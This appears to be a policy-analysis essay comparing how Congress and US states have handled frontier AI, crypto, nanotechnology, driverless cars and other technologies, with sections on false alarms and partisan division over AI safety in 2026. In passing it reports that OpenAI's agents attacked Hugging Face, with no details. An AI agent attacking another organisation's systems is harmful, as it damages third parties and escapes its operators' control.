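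California's later session followed the same pattern. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) groups the main bills under employment, health care, advertising and chatbots. The September alarm had some effect in the state. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) reports that the governor told state agencies on 18 September to write AI safety regulations, two years after he vetoed SB 1047. But he did this by executive order, which took none of the legislature's time. When Newsom signed the session's last AI bills twelve days later, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) put worker protections in its headline.

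Federal pressure may partly explain the mix of subjects. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws listed child safety and data-centre infrastructure among the subjects that the federal government should leave to the states. Babwah Brennen thinks this made legislators more comfortable working on them, although both would have drawn plenty of attention anyway. A state that regulated frontier developers, by contrast, risked a federal lawsuit and the loss of broadband funding.

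### Whether the subjects compete

MultiState's tally of 271 major state actions on AI up to the end of 2025, including regulations and executive orders, gives the hopeful argument some support. California had 38, Texas 16, Illinois and New York 15 each, and Utah 14. Three of the top four now have frontier laws, and Illinois ranked among them before it passed its law. But all three are large, Democratic-controlled states with professional legislatures that pass more laws on most subjects. Texas and Utah have taken about as many actions on AI as Illinois without regulating frontier developers.

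Evidence that frontier bills borrow from other AI laws is harder to find. California's Adam's Law, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, is the only American law that makes companion-chatbot companies assess the risks to children and submit to independent child-safety audits, according to Tobey and colleagues. It could accustom companies and officials to outside audits, which the vetoed SB 1047 would also have required. But it can't have been the model for Illinois, whose legislature had voted for frontier audits months earlier. Engine, an advocacy group for startups, describes the Illinois bill in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) as building on the frontier laws of California and New York and adding audits from 2028.

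Precedents can also discourage legislators. In 2026 Colorado's legislature sharply cut back the broad AI law it had delayed the year before. Babwah Brennen describes a near-total collapse, across the states, of broad protections like Colorado's against discrimination by AI systems. A legislator who watched this might well conclude that broad duties on AI companies are not worth the trouble.

Marsha Blackburn's 2025 amendment against the ban on state AI laws is the best example of concern about another subject helping legislation on catastrophic risk. Tennessee was concerned about its musicians, but the amendment also left California and New York free to enact their frontier laws a few months later. It also shows why the exemptions in Trump's order matter. If Congress overrides only state laws on catastrophic risk, as the FRONTIER Act would, legislators who care mainly about musicians or children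 have much less reason to object.

It is unclear whether chatbot laws are crowding out frontier laws. Chatbot laws multiplied between 2025 and 2026 while the number of states passing full frontier laws fell from two to one, but the frontier counts are too small to establish a trend, and the one new law was stricter than its predecessors. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, still lists safety guardrails among the main themes of the year's state bills and expects more in 2027. It is campaigning for a single national approach, so it has a reason to stress how much the states are doing.

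On the day in September 2026 when ten members asked House leaders for votes on AI safety bills, the House passed the bill on data centres' power costs. But the Speaker was playing down the danger from AI and would probably have left the safety bills waiting whatever else was on the calendar.

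## Which view best predicts the five outcomes

Of the five technologies, the metaverse is the only one Congress has clearly dropped, and crypto is the only one on which it has passed a law that puts duties on the companies involved. An explanation of legislative attention should account for both outcomes, but so far each view has been tested against only one case at a time.

The table lists six possible causes alongside the two outcomes. It covers only Congress, because the European Union or the American states would need different entries. It includes causes present up to about three years after publicity peaked, so that they come before the attention they might explain. For AI, the cut-off is December 2026. A question mark means that a reasonable person could give the opposite answer.

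| | People or money exposed | Visible harm | Organised group wanting a law | Agency or budget in place | Stable legal definition | Rivalry between countries | Lasting attention | Binding federal law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | Yes? | No | No? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes? | No |
| Driverless cars | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes? | No? | Yes? | No |
| Crypto | Yes | Yes | Yes | No? | No | No? | Yes | Yes |
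| Metaverse | No | No | No? | No | No | Yes? | No | No |
| Frontier AI | Yes | Yes? | Yes | Yes? | No? | Yes | Yes? | No |

### Reasons for the entries

Crypto has the clearest exposure, because FTX's customers alone were missing about $8 billion. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots built on frontier models. Driverless cars had very few passengers by 2021, and virtual worlds had few users by 2025. Nanotechnology is harder to judge, because factories and cosmetics makers were using nanomaterials by 2008 but nobody knew how many people came into contact with them.

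Elaine Herzberg's death and the collapse of FTX were national news. The metaverse prompted worries about harassment but had no disaster, and the best-known early warning about nanotechnology was about fish. Whether AI has had a comparable disaster depends on the type of harm. Deepfakes have hurt identifiable people and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but nothing has happened on the scale that the frontier bills aim to prevent.

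Carmakers wanted exemptions from old standards, crypto companies wanted relief from the SEC, and AI companies want relief from state laws. All three groups needed Congress for a lasting solution. Metaverse companies had a trade association but could operate without a statute. Universities and laboratories with nanotechnology grants seldom needed a new law to keep their funding. The metaverse and nanotechnology cases are doubtful because a group that wants money also wants something from the legislature.

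Nanotechnology had a coordinated federal programme from 2000, and NHTSA regulated cars long before self-driving cars existed. No agency had continuing responsibility for the metaverse. Crypto had two regulators but no agreement on which was in charge, so it gets a No, although the SEC was active enough to sue Coinbase. Frontier AI has a federal testing centre that depends on executive decisions. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee approved Jay Obernolte's bill to put the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

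The federal nanotechnology programme defines its subject by size, and the National Science and Technology Council was still using the same size range in April 2026. NHTSA adopted engineers' numbered scale of driving automation in 2016, but the bills that would have written a definition into federal law failed. The SEC and the crypto industry fought mainly over whether a token was a security. Even the name "metaverse" fell out of use. American bills on frontier AI tend to share a computing threshold, but the EU's is lower, and the revenue test in the House drafts changed within weeks.

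China comes up constantly in debates on AI, and more than 60 countries set up nanotechnology programmes after the American one. The metaverse gets a doubtful Yes because its only mention in federal law is in the CHIPS and Science Act, which was largely about competing with China. Early disputes over driverless cars were mostly about safety and state powers, though members of Congress now bring up China too. Disputes among American banks, companies and regulators shaped the crypto bills, even though Trump promised to make the United States the world's crypto capital.

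Crypto passes the three-year test easily. Nanotechnology passes on its budget and recurring reviews but would fail if judged by hearings. Driverless cars pass with a gap in the middle, and AI passes only if its publicity peaked in 2023. The last column counts federal statutes that put new duties on companies. Crypto has the 2021 reporting rules and the GENIUS Act. Reporting by nanomaterial companies doesn't count because the EPA required it under a 1976 law, and the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois don't count because they are not federal. Members of Congress have introduced many AI bills. The Next Web's *Cure cancer, cage the chatbots* describes a cluster of them from around 4 July 2026, some promoting AI and others restraining it, and predicts that almost none will pass.

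### How the four views score

The table has no column for publicity because all five technologies had it. Taken strictly, the publicity view predicts that Congress would lose interest in each technology once coverage faded. That is right for the metaverse, half right for driverless cars, and wrong for crypto and nanotechnology. Coverage of AI has not yet faded enough to test the prediction. The view is much better at explaining why Congress took up these technologies, which the table doesn't measure.

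The events view's two columns, exposure and harm, each match lasting attention in four of the five cases. Exposure misses driverless cars, which had a House-passed bill before they had customers, and harm misses nanotechnology. If either exposure or harm is enough, the view gets all five right, but the nanotechnology match looks accidental. Appropriations continued because agencies had programmes to run, and there is little sign that members of Congress voted for the money because people were using nano-sized ingredients in sunscreen.

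The organised-interest view also predicts four of the five outcomes, again missing nanotechnology. It would predict all five if universities and laboratories counted as an organised group, and that No is doubtful. The institutions view predicts four as well, missing crypto, and would predict all five if the SEC counted as an agency already in place, which is also debatable.

A stable definition matches lasting attention in three of the five cases, and rivalry matches it in two. Rivalry may still affect the kind of attention a technology gets, since it is an argument for research money and against regulation.

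No column beats a guess made without any knowledge of the technologies, either on lasting attention or on binding law. The best score on lasting attention is four out of five, which answering "yes" every time would also get. Exposure, harm and an organised group each get three out of five on binding law, where answering "no" every time would get four.

Combinations of factors predict the outcomes better. In all five cases, attention lasted if either an organised group wanted a law or an agency or budget was already in place, and it ended if neither was true. Agencies kept attention on nanotechnology going, and companies kept bringing crypto back. For binding law, the combination that fits is an organised group that wants a law and no agency with settled authority, and only crypto had both. This makes some sense, because companies that can't get a lasting answer from a regulator have to go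 to Congress, but the fit depends on the same doubtful entry for the SEC.

### What chance alone would produce

Suppose someone filled in the six cause columns by tossing a coin. A column of five entries can come out in 2⁵ = 32 ways, and only one of them matches a given outcome exactly. The chance that all six columns miss is (31/32)⁶, or about 83 per cent, so the chance that at least one matches is

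1 − (31/32)⁶ ≈ 17 per cent.

A researcher would probably also treat a column that was wrong every time as a finding, since "agencies prevent laws" is as publishable as "agencies cause laws". Two of the 32 possible patterns then count as a success, and the chance that at least one of six columns succeeds by luck rises to 1 − (30/32)⁶, about 32 per cent.

That estimate still understates how easily a column could match by chance. Four of the five entries for lasting attention are Yes, so random guesses that came up Yes four times in five would match more often. One column would have a 0.8⁴ × 0.2 chance of matching all five entries, about 8 per cent, and the chance that at least one of six columns matched would be about 40 per cent.

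A rule that combines two conditions, such as "has this and lacks that", is much more likely than a single cause to pick out crypto alone by luck. With coin-flip entries, each of the other four technologies has a three-in-four chance of failing at least one condition, so a given pair works with probability (3/4)⁴, about 32 per cent. Six columns make fifteen pairs, so nearly five should work by luck, and six do in the table. The chance that at least one pair works by luck is about 91 per cent.

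So a pair of conditions gets almost no support from explaining the crypto law. Some of the six successful pairs are absurd. Under one of them, Congress passes binding laws on technologies that lack both a stable definition and foreign rivals. The sensible pairs are more credible only because the case histories support them, through the order of events and what companies and members of Congress were visibly trying to do.

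Five cases can refute a claim that something always or never happens. Driverless cars show that a death on national news is not enough to produce a federal law, and more cases would not change that. Nanotechnology suggests that attention can also last without a disaster, but this is less secure because it holds only if budgets and recurring reviews count as lasting attention. Five cases cannot show how often each thing happens or which cause matters most.

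### Five technologies chosen for their hype

All five technologies were included because they were hyped, so they cannot show how publicity affects long-term attention from Congress without an unhyped technology for comparison. If publicity made no difference, and Congress gave the same attention to subjects that never made the news, the five cases would look exactly as they do now.

Most new American cars carry a recorder that stores data from the seconds around a crash. Few people have heard of it, but Congress used a 2015 highway bill to make the data the property of the car's owner or lessee. A table with ten such technologies might make agencies and must-pass bills look far more important.

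The choice of cases also favours technologies that people remember. Nanotechnology is a well-known example of lasting support partly because its programme lasted long enough to publish yearly reports and commission reviews. A technology that Congress discussed for one session in 1998 and then forgot would leave little trace and would probably be left out. The metaverse is recent enough to be remembered, but in ten years a comparison like this one might omit it and show attention lasting in every case.

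The entries were also decided after the outcomes were known, which may bias the eleven of the thirty that are doubtful. When a subject has faded, it is easy to conclude that its lobbying was weak. If Congress had passed a metaverse act, the XR Association would probably look like a strong early lobby.

### Four technologies outside the set

Drones, quantum computing, genetically modified food and children's use of social media offer a partial check on the combinations above, which were not based on these four cases. They are not a random sample, though, because all four are well known.

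**Drones.** In 2012 Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to bring civilian drones safely into American airspace by September 2015. Publicity about delivery drones had probably peaked by about 2015, but Congress continued to legislate on drones. After a federal court struck down the FAA's registration rule for hobbyists in 2017, Congress restored it that December in the annual defense act. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, reports that the defense act for 2026 included a new joint drone program.

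Drones had an agency and an eager industry, so the prediction that attention would last is correct. The rule about binding law fails, because a statute requires drone owners to register even though the FAA already had wide authority. The agency's existence helped to produce that law, since a court ruling against the FAA gave Congress a specific problem to fix.

**Quantum computing.** Quantum computers use the physics of very small systems to work on certain problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. Hardly anyone depends on them yet, and they have hurt nobody. Congress nonetheless passed the National Quantum Initiative Act in December 2018 to speed up research for economic and national security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Quantum Computing* (2023). The act set up a coordinated research programme much like the one for nanotechnology.

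The main funding authorisations in the National Quantum Initiative Act ended in 2023, but the act itself continues. This is why Nextgov's *Senate committee approves quantum reauthorization bill with 7 amendments* (2026) says the act expired in the autumn of 2023, while GovCIO Media's *Lawmakers Considering Quantum Legislation Reauthorization* says it runs until 2029. A renewal bill from December 2024 failed. On 14 April 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved a new one, which the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Led by Young and Cantwell, National Quantum Initiative Reauthorization Act* (2026) supported on grounds of security and competitiveness. The House Science Committee approved its own version by voice vote. In June a member tried to attach the renewal to a larger bill through an amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026). Johnson (2026), in *The US wants its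 quantum lead to turn into factories and supply*, reports that by November there was support in both parties for spending more to stay ahead of China.

Legislators have kept paying attention to quantum technology even though it has had no accidents and has few users, which favours the institutions view. An expiring programme gave the committees a reason to return to the subject. Rivalry with China predicted the outcomes poorly in the table but looks more important here, and companies that hope to sell quantum machines also praised the programme's renewal.

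But the same bill would terminate the US National Nanotechnology Program 180 days after enactment, while extending the quantum initiative to the end of 2034, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's section-by-section summary, *National Quantum Initiative Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026). The White House science office would wind the programme down and reassign its responsibilities. None of the seven amendments that Nextgov describes would change this. A year earlier, a National Academies panel had recommended keeping the programme. According to the White House supplement published in the same month as the vote, 20 federal departments, agencies and commissions were part of the nanotechnology initiative.

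Research on nanoscale materials would continue without the programme, as it has in Britain and Japan, but the coordination, reports and outside reviews that the institutions view relies on would lose their legal basis. If the bill passes, the best American example of that view will have lasted about 23 years as a statute and ended as one section of a law on a newer technology. A newer subject would then have displaced an older one, as in Downs's cycle, but much more slowly than the cycle suggests.

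**Genetically modified food.** The federal government decided in 1986 to regulate genetically engineered products through existing agencies and laws. Public alarm was highest around 2000, when a modified maize that regulators had approved only for animals turned up in taco shells. For years afterwards Congress passed no general law on genetically modified food. Then Vermont required labels on it from 1 July 2016. Food companies, which faced different labels in different states, asked Congress to override state laws. In July 2015 the House had passed a bill to block state labelling laws, by 275 to 150, but a Senate cloture vote on a similar measure failed in March 2016, by 48 to 49. Within two weeks of Vermont's deadline both chambers had passed a compromise that replaced state labelling laws with a national disclosure requirement.

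Attention was still there, or had returned, fifteen years after the peak. Again, a binding law passed even though agencies were already in place. The deciding factor seems to have been a state law that was about to cost a well-organised industry money. The table has no column for that. Adding one would create a seventh chance to find a match by luck, and the explanation doesn't fit driverless cars well, because companies have sought relief from state rules since 2017 without getting it.

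**Children's use of social media.** Exposure and visible harm are greater here than for any of the five technologies. In February 2026 an installation in Los Angeles showed pictures of 50 children who died because of online harm. A photograph of it appears in Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026), which reports on the deadlock between the chambers. Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn first introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in 2022, after a former Facebook employee's disclosures the previous autumn. The Senate passed it by 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it.

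In June 2026 the House passed its own kids online safety package by 267 to 117. The package left out the "duty of care", a legal obligation on platforms to take reasonable steps against harm to young users, which senators consider essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). On 5 August a Senate committee unanimously approved Blumenthal's bill, but the chambers still had to work out their differences (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*).

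The events view predicts attention well here, and parents who lost children have lobbied persistently without much money. But after four years of attention and two lopsided Senate votes, Congress still has not put a duty of care into law, even though its record includes more deaths in this case than for any of the five technologies.

All four outside cases fit the combination for attention, since each had an organised group or an agency in place and attention lasted. This was not a hard test, because guessing "yes" each time would again have done equally well. A harder test would include technologies that Congress forgot. The combination for binding law does worse, because drones and genetically modified food both got binding laws with agencies already in place. It is probably best to drop that rule.

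### A study large enough to settle it

The closest existing model comes from *Determinants of Science Policy Change and the Need for Reform* (Schneiderman, 2016), a study of 1,224 federal laws from 1947 to 2010. Schneiderman measured how much Congress did on science, health, transport, education and housing by counting the lines about laws passed in each two-year term in the *Congressional Quarterly Almanac*, a yearly record of Congress. She then tested eleven possible causes, including the party balance, the president's proposals, the public mood and the federal deficit. For science, only the number of days that committees spent on hearings about bills was statistically significant. Each extra day was associated with about 14 more lines of coverage.

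That would suit the institutions view, since committee specialists seem to matter more for science than the president or the public does. But the study had only 31 terms to compare and eleven possible causes to test. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, eleven unrelated causes would produce at least one false positive about 43 per cent of the time. Committees also hold hearings on bills they already expect to pass, so the hearings may be a sign of coming laws rather than their cause. And the study explains laws, whereas the dispute between the four views is mainly about attention.

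A better study would choose technologies without regard to fame, using patent classes or categories of research grants, which include technologies that never reached Congress. The Congressional Research Service (2024) list of science and technology issues before Congress, which includes AI, quantum computing, immersive technology, blockchain and children online, would be convenient, but a subject must already have legislators' attention to get onto it.

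The researchers would record the causes at a fixed date for each technology, such as the year its patents first passed a certain number, and people who did not know the outcomes would do the coding. The researchers would follow each technology for at least ten years, including work done under other names. The sample would have to include both technologies that were hyped and technologies that were not.

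The number of technologies needed depends on how strong the causes are. If attention lasts for 70 per cent of technologies that have an organised lobby and 30 per cent of those that don't, a little over 40 technologies would usually be enough to detect the difference. If the figures are 60 and 40 per cent, it would take about 190. There may not be 190 separate emerging technologies with good records, and separating four causes that tend to occur together would take even more.

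Comparing state legislatures would help with the shortage of cases. All fifty face the same technology and much the same national publicity at the same time, but their agencies, industries and local accidents differ. States copy one another and react to Congress, so a study could not treat them as fifty independent cases.

Timing would help most in choosing between the views, because they differ on when attention should rise. The publicity view predicts a rise after news coverage increases, and the events view predicts one after accidents, whether or not the national press covers them. The organised-interest view predicts a rise after companies increase their spending, or after a court or a state threatens their business. The institutions view predicts a rise as a programme's authority comes up for renewal. Congress sets those expiry dates years in advance, so neither news coverage nor lobbying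 in the renewal year can have caused them. If hearings on technologies with expiring programmes rise on schedule, and hearings on similar technologies without such programmes don't, that would be much stronger evidence for the institutions view than more Yes and No entries would be.

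## What missed predictions and party division do to attention

Attention to a technology can turn into backlash against the people who warned about it. Fifteen months after Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, Vice President JD Vance told a successor summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. People usually explain such reversals by saying either that the warnings did not come true and the public lost trust, or that the parties took sides and the subject stalled.

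### Tornado warnings and the cry-wolf effect

Much of the research on false alarms concerns tornadoes, because the US National Weather Service issues many tornado warnings and about three-quarters of them are false. The service tracks these with a false alarm ratio, F / (F + H), where F is the number of warnings not followed by a tornado and H is the number that were. If people respond less as the ratio rises, that is a cry-wolf effect.

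The strongest evidence for the effect comes from casualty data. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios. When the ratio rose by one standard deviation, expected deaths rose by 12 to 29 per cent and injuries by 14 to 32 per cent, other things being equal. But the study had no data on whether people took shelter.

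For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed 804 people within a month of severe weather in their counties. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have acted on the warning. The estimates imply that a ratio ten points higher went with roughly 18 per cent lower odds of acting. Yet respondents had little idea what the ratio was. Nearly 65 per cent rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although more than half of all warnings in most areas were false. Trust in local forecasters predicted these ratings, but the actual ratio did not.

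A larger study found no such effect on behaviour. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, ran four online surveys of about 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States. A county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether people said they had taken protective action. A false alarm would make 58 per cent more likely to follow the next warning, by their own account, though 44 per cent said it would make them more critical. An effect would be hard to detect in this region because nearly everyone there hears mostly false alarms. The average county ratio was about 87 per cent, and for almost a third of respondents it was 100 per cent.

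Experiments have not settled the question either. Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes one in which participants decided whether to salt icy roads, with advice from a computer. Those who got nine extra false alarms, which raised the false-alarm ratio from 64 to 68 per cent, were less likely to follow the advice, though the effect was moderate. Lim and her co-authors cite the same experiment as evidence against a cry-wolf effect, because lowering the ratio did not significantly improve compliance.

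Missed predictions probably have a modest effect on attention, which seems to work through trust more than through the number of past errors. This fits *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015), whose regional survey found that people who thought the warning system inaccurate trusted the Weather Service less and were less likely to say they would act on a hypothetical warning. Missed tornadoes and false alarms both reduced trust.

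### What legislators do after a false alarm

A family that heeds a tornado warning spends a short time in the basement and soon finds out whether the warning was right. Acting on a warning about AI takes a legislature days of committee time and a fight with an industry, and it may be years before anyone knows whether the warning was justified. Legislators also have opponents who will remind them of their mistakes. These differences could make the cry-wolf effect stronger or weaker in politics, and the weather studies cannot show which.

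The 2009 swine flu pandemic is a closer comparison. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an H1N1 pandemic in June 2009, governments bought vaccines in bulk, and the disease proved much milder than they had feared. A year later the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, made up of national legislators from 47 countries, debated what had gone wrong. In its resolution, *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010), the Assembly criticized wasted public money and unjustified fear, and said the WHO had vastly overestimated the danger at the outset. The vote was 60 to 1, according to CIDRAP News' *Council of Europe affirms critique of WHO's pandemic response* (2010), though most members did not take part.

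These legislators stayed interested after the false alarm, but their attention shifted to the people who had raised it, and above all to whether drug companies had influenced them. The WHO denied any improper influence. The Assembly also worried that falling confidence in health agencies could be disastrous in a more severe pandemic.

France seems to bear out that worry, though budget savings alone could explain why its mask reserve shrank. Its health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, had ordered enormous stocks for a flu that killed 342 people there. The Irish Times' *France pays a high price for ignoring those who predicted a pandemic* (2020) says the episode destroyed her career and left politicians wary of overreacting. The French Senate's inquiry into Covid found that the state's reserve of masks fell from nearly 2 billion in 2009 to about 100 million in 2019. But the inquiry blamed decisions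 from 2013 onwards, which is late for a reaction to 2009.

### Whether the AI warnings were false alarms

In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gave no date or probability, so the absence of such a catastrophe since then has not proved it wrong.

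The Weather Service's formula is useless for such warnings. Nobody would be left to record a hit, so H must be zero, and the ratio is 1 as soon as a single dated warning expires, whether the danger was 1 per cent or 50 per cent. Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now?*, make a similar point about forecasts of climate catastrophe, which people can observe "only in their failure".

Some warnings about AI did have dates. In July 2023 Amodei warned senators that AI could make biological attacks possible for more people within two or three years. Three years later nobody had carried out a mass-casualty attack with AI's help. But his claim was about what the models would be able to do, and in May 2025 Anthropic tightened the safeguards on a new model because it could no longer rule out that the model would help novices make such weapons. Sceptics and supporters could therefore both cite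 the record since 2023.

The change in official language came too early for missed predictions to explain it. The organisers of the February 2025 Paris summit had replaced "safety" in its title with "action", and the United States and Britain refused to sign the closing declaration. Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the United States dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute. By then the extinction statement was only about two years old, and Amodei's deadline had not arrived.

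A change of president explains much of the American shift, but the British shift happened under one government. Labour had promised binding rules on frontier models seven months before it renamed the institute. Competition probably mattered in both countries. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a cheap and capable model a few weeks before the summit, and governments wanted AI investment.

The argument from failed predictions became prominent afterwards. In August 2025, when many users found OpenAI's GPT-5 a smaller advance than they had expected, the White House adviser David Sacks said the "doomer" narratives had been wrong. His claim looks more like a defence of existing policy than a cause of it. By the end of the year, Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which introduced interviews with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others for MIT Technology Review, called it "a weird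 time to be an AI doomer".

Some people who think AI is dangerous make the same complaint. Gary Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that claims of imminent artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental work) made governments eager for unreliable systems and drew attention away from present harms such as cybercrime. He also thinks that, because of these claims, nobody may listen when such an AI does arrive.

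The autumn of 2026 is evidence against the strongest version of that fear. Members of Congress responded quickly to the September warnings, even though officials had played safety down for a year and a half. If the 2023 warnings had used up legislators' trust, the response should have been weaker. But the new warnings came soon after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, so legislators had an incident to point to as well as a prediction. This case therefore doesn't show how they would have responded to a warning without an incident.

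### Forecasts that were too slow

Many forecasters have underestimated progress in AI. In 2021 professional forecasters working for the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt predicted that the best AI would score about 13 per cent on a test of competition mathematics by June 2022, but it scored 50 per cent. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, people with strong forecasting records gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6 per cent. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025.

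These forecasts were about ability, and a model that does well at mathematics is not necessarily dangerous. They still weaken the claim that people who expected rapid progress have been consistently wrong. Driverless cars, by contrast, arrived years later than companies had promised, so the record of one technology is a poor guide to how forecasts of another will turn out.

Suppose an evacuation costs C and an eruption that catches people at home costs L. Evacuating is worthwhile when the chance of an eruption is above C / L. If L is twenty times C, officials should evacuate at a 5 per cent chance, and up to 95 per cent of the evacuations they order near that threshold will not be followed by an eruption. A high false alarm ratio can therefore be a sign of good judgement. Officials also lose trust with each false alarm, which raises the threshold somewhat.

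*Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms* contrasts two volcanic crises. No major eruption followed the 1976 evacuation around La Soufrière in the Caribbean, but later reviewers judged the decision justified. The failure to evacuate the area around Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia, where an eruption killed more than 20,000 people in 1985, still draws criticism. Bachelot's case suggests that politicians do not always get as fair a review as the La Soufrière decision did.

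Tornado forecasters have had to choose between false alarms and missed storms. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* describes how false alarms came under scrutiny after the deadly season of 2011, when almost 80 per cent of warnings around Birmingham, Alabama, were false. Since 2012 the false alarm ratio has fallen, but forecasters also catch a smaller share of tornadoes and give less notice. Simmons and Sutter had estimated that false alarms caused about as many deaths as short notice, so lives saved by reducing one could be lost by worsening the other.

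A legislature that acts on an exaggerated warning about AI burdens companies and makes its members look foolish. If it instead relies on forecasts of slow progress, it may write rules for the wrong technology, as the European Commission did in its first draft of the AI Act. Legislators could fix that mistake because ChatGPT appeared before the text was final, but a loss of control over a highly capable system might not be fixable.

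Stating a probability should reduce the loss of trust. PreventionWeb's *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* summarises two experiments in which people understood and trusted warnings more when the warnings gave the chance of a tornado. But it is hard to get people to notice such a warning. Rode and Fischbeck found that catastrophic climate forecasts had a smaller online presence when they mentioned uncertainty, and that scientists mentioned it far more often than other people. Legislators who follow the news are therefore likely to hear the most confident forecasts.

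### How a new subject becomes partisan

Whether a warning seems false depends partly on whether the listener trusts the speaker, and in American politics that trust often follows party. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied how state legislators came to divide over AI and identified four partisan triggers. They surveyed 129 legislative offices in 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022, and traced four sets of debates over laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado between 2019 and 2022.

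A 2019 Idaho bill covered software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. Its first version required proof that the software was free of bias, and legislators argued about whether racial bias was a problem at all. The Republican sponsor dropped that requirement and kept a rule letting the public inspect how the software worked. The bill then passed unanimously.

Party division can depend on the policy tool. Both parties supported a 2019 Illinois law that required employers to tell applicants when AI would assess their video interviews. Two years later, a bloc of Republicans voted against an amendment that required some employers to report applicants' race, although the amendment had no enforcement provisions. In the survey, 67 per cent of Democrats preferred formal regulation, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans.

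When Colorado debated AI in insurance pricing in 2021, ten insurance associations opposed the bill, twelve civil-rights, consumer and economic-justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. The bill passed on a party-line vote. The next year, when the state debated a bill to limit facial recognition, six academics supported it, the police were divided, and it won some Republican votes.

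Each policy field has its own community of specialists, or subsystem, with its own habits of argument. Colorado's facial recognition bill covered schools as well as the police, which kept it from becoming another fight about crime. Jacobson and her co-authors call this "subsystem shopping", the practice of attaching a new subject to whichever field offers the easiest politics. Unlike campaigners who move from Congress to the courts, those who shop for a subsystem may stay in the same legislature and present AI as a matter of privacy instead of crime.

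The survey is weak evidence for agreement between the parties. The researchers wrote to 7,355 legislators, and about 2 per cent responded, none of them from California or Texas. Republicans made up 65 per cent of the sample but only 54 per cent of all state legislators. With about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, a gap between the parties has to be around 18 points to be statistically significant, so the parties could differ widely even where the survey found "no significant difference". The survey also predates ChatGPT. The case studies are more informative, but all four end in a law, so they cannot show how often party conflict stops a bill.

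The triggers nevertheless describe the frontier AI bills fairly well. Loss of control is a new problem that neither party had claimed as its own, which helps explain why Hawley and Blumenthal could work together on it. The early bills also used milder tools. The researchers warn that agreement on light rules may be a "pseudo-consensus", in which one party sees disclosure as a first step towards stricter rules and the other sees it as a way to avoid them. The frontier bills have moved from published safety plans towards audits and shutdown powers, on which the parties are more likely to disagree.

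Members of Congress are also choosing among subsystems when they propose to put frontier AI under the Energy, Homeland Security or Commerce department. Roll Call quotes Lori Trahan, who did not want the work hidden inside the national security agencies, defending the choice of Commerce as "out in the open where the public can see it". But Republicans may find it easiest to accept government power over companies when it concerns national security.

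### The "hoax" remarks of September 2026

President Trump's response to the September warnings could have made the division much sharper. On 14 September, in a series of social media posts, he called the danger a hoax and asked why the leaders of an industry would want regulation (Stan 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*). He compared it with the investigations into his links with Russia and with his two impeachments, according to Solender, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Basu (2026) observes in *I am the Hoax Buster* that this made the safety debate personal. Republicans who took the warnings seriously now risked seeming disloyal.

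Speaker Mike Johnson was milder, saying that talk of AI wiping out humanity was overstated and that companies could police themselves and slow down if they wished. He thought a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. In the survey of state legislators, only 8 per cent of Republicans chose industry self-regulation over some form of government oversight, so his position was unusual in his party, at least among the few who responded.

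Other Republicans doubted the motives behind the warnings. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) found members who dismissed them as a money grab by the AI companies. Vance had made a related argument in Paris, saying that governments should be suspicious of large companies that ask for safety rules. European parliamentarians had reacted to swine flu in much the same way. Distrust of the companies can also lead legislators to support government oversight. Hawley wants the government to test AI models because he does not trust the companies to do it.

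Many Republicans disagreed with the president. More than a dozen members told the broadcaster MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Thom Tillis of North Carolina rejected the word "hoax", though he wanted industry to design the rules first and Congress to write some of them into law. The administration was also split over whether to rein in AI, according to Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026). Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, appeared at the same Washington event on AI that week.

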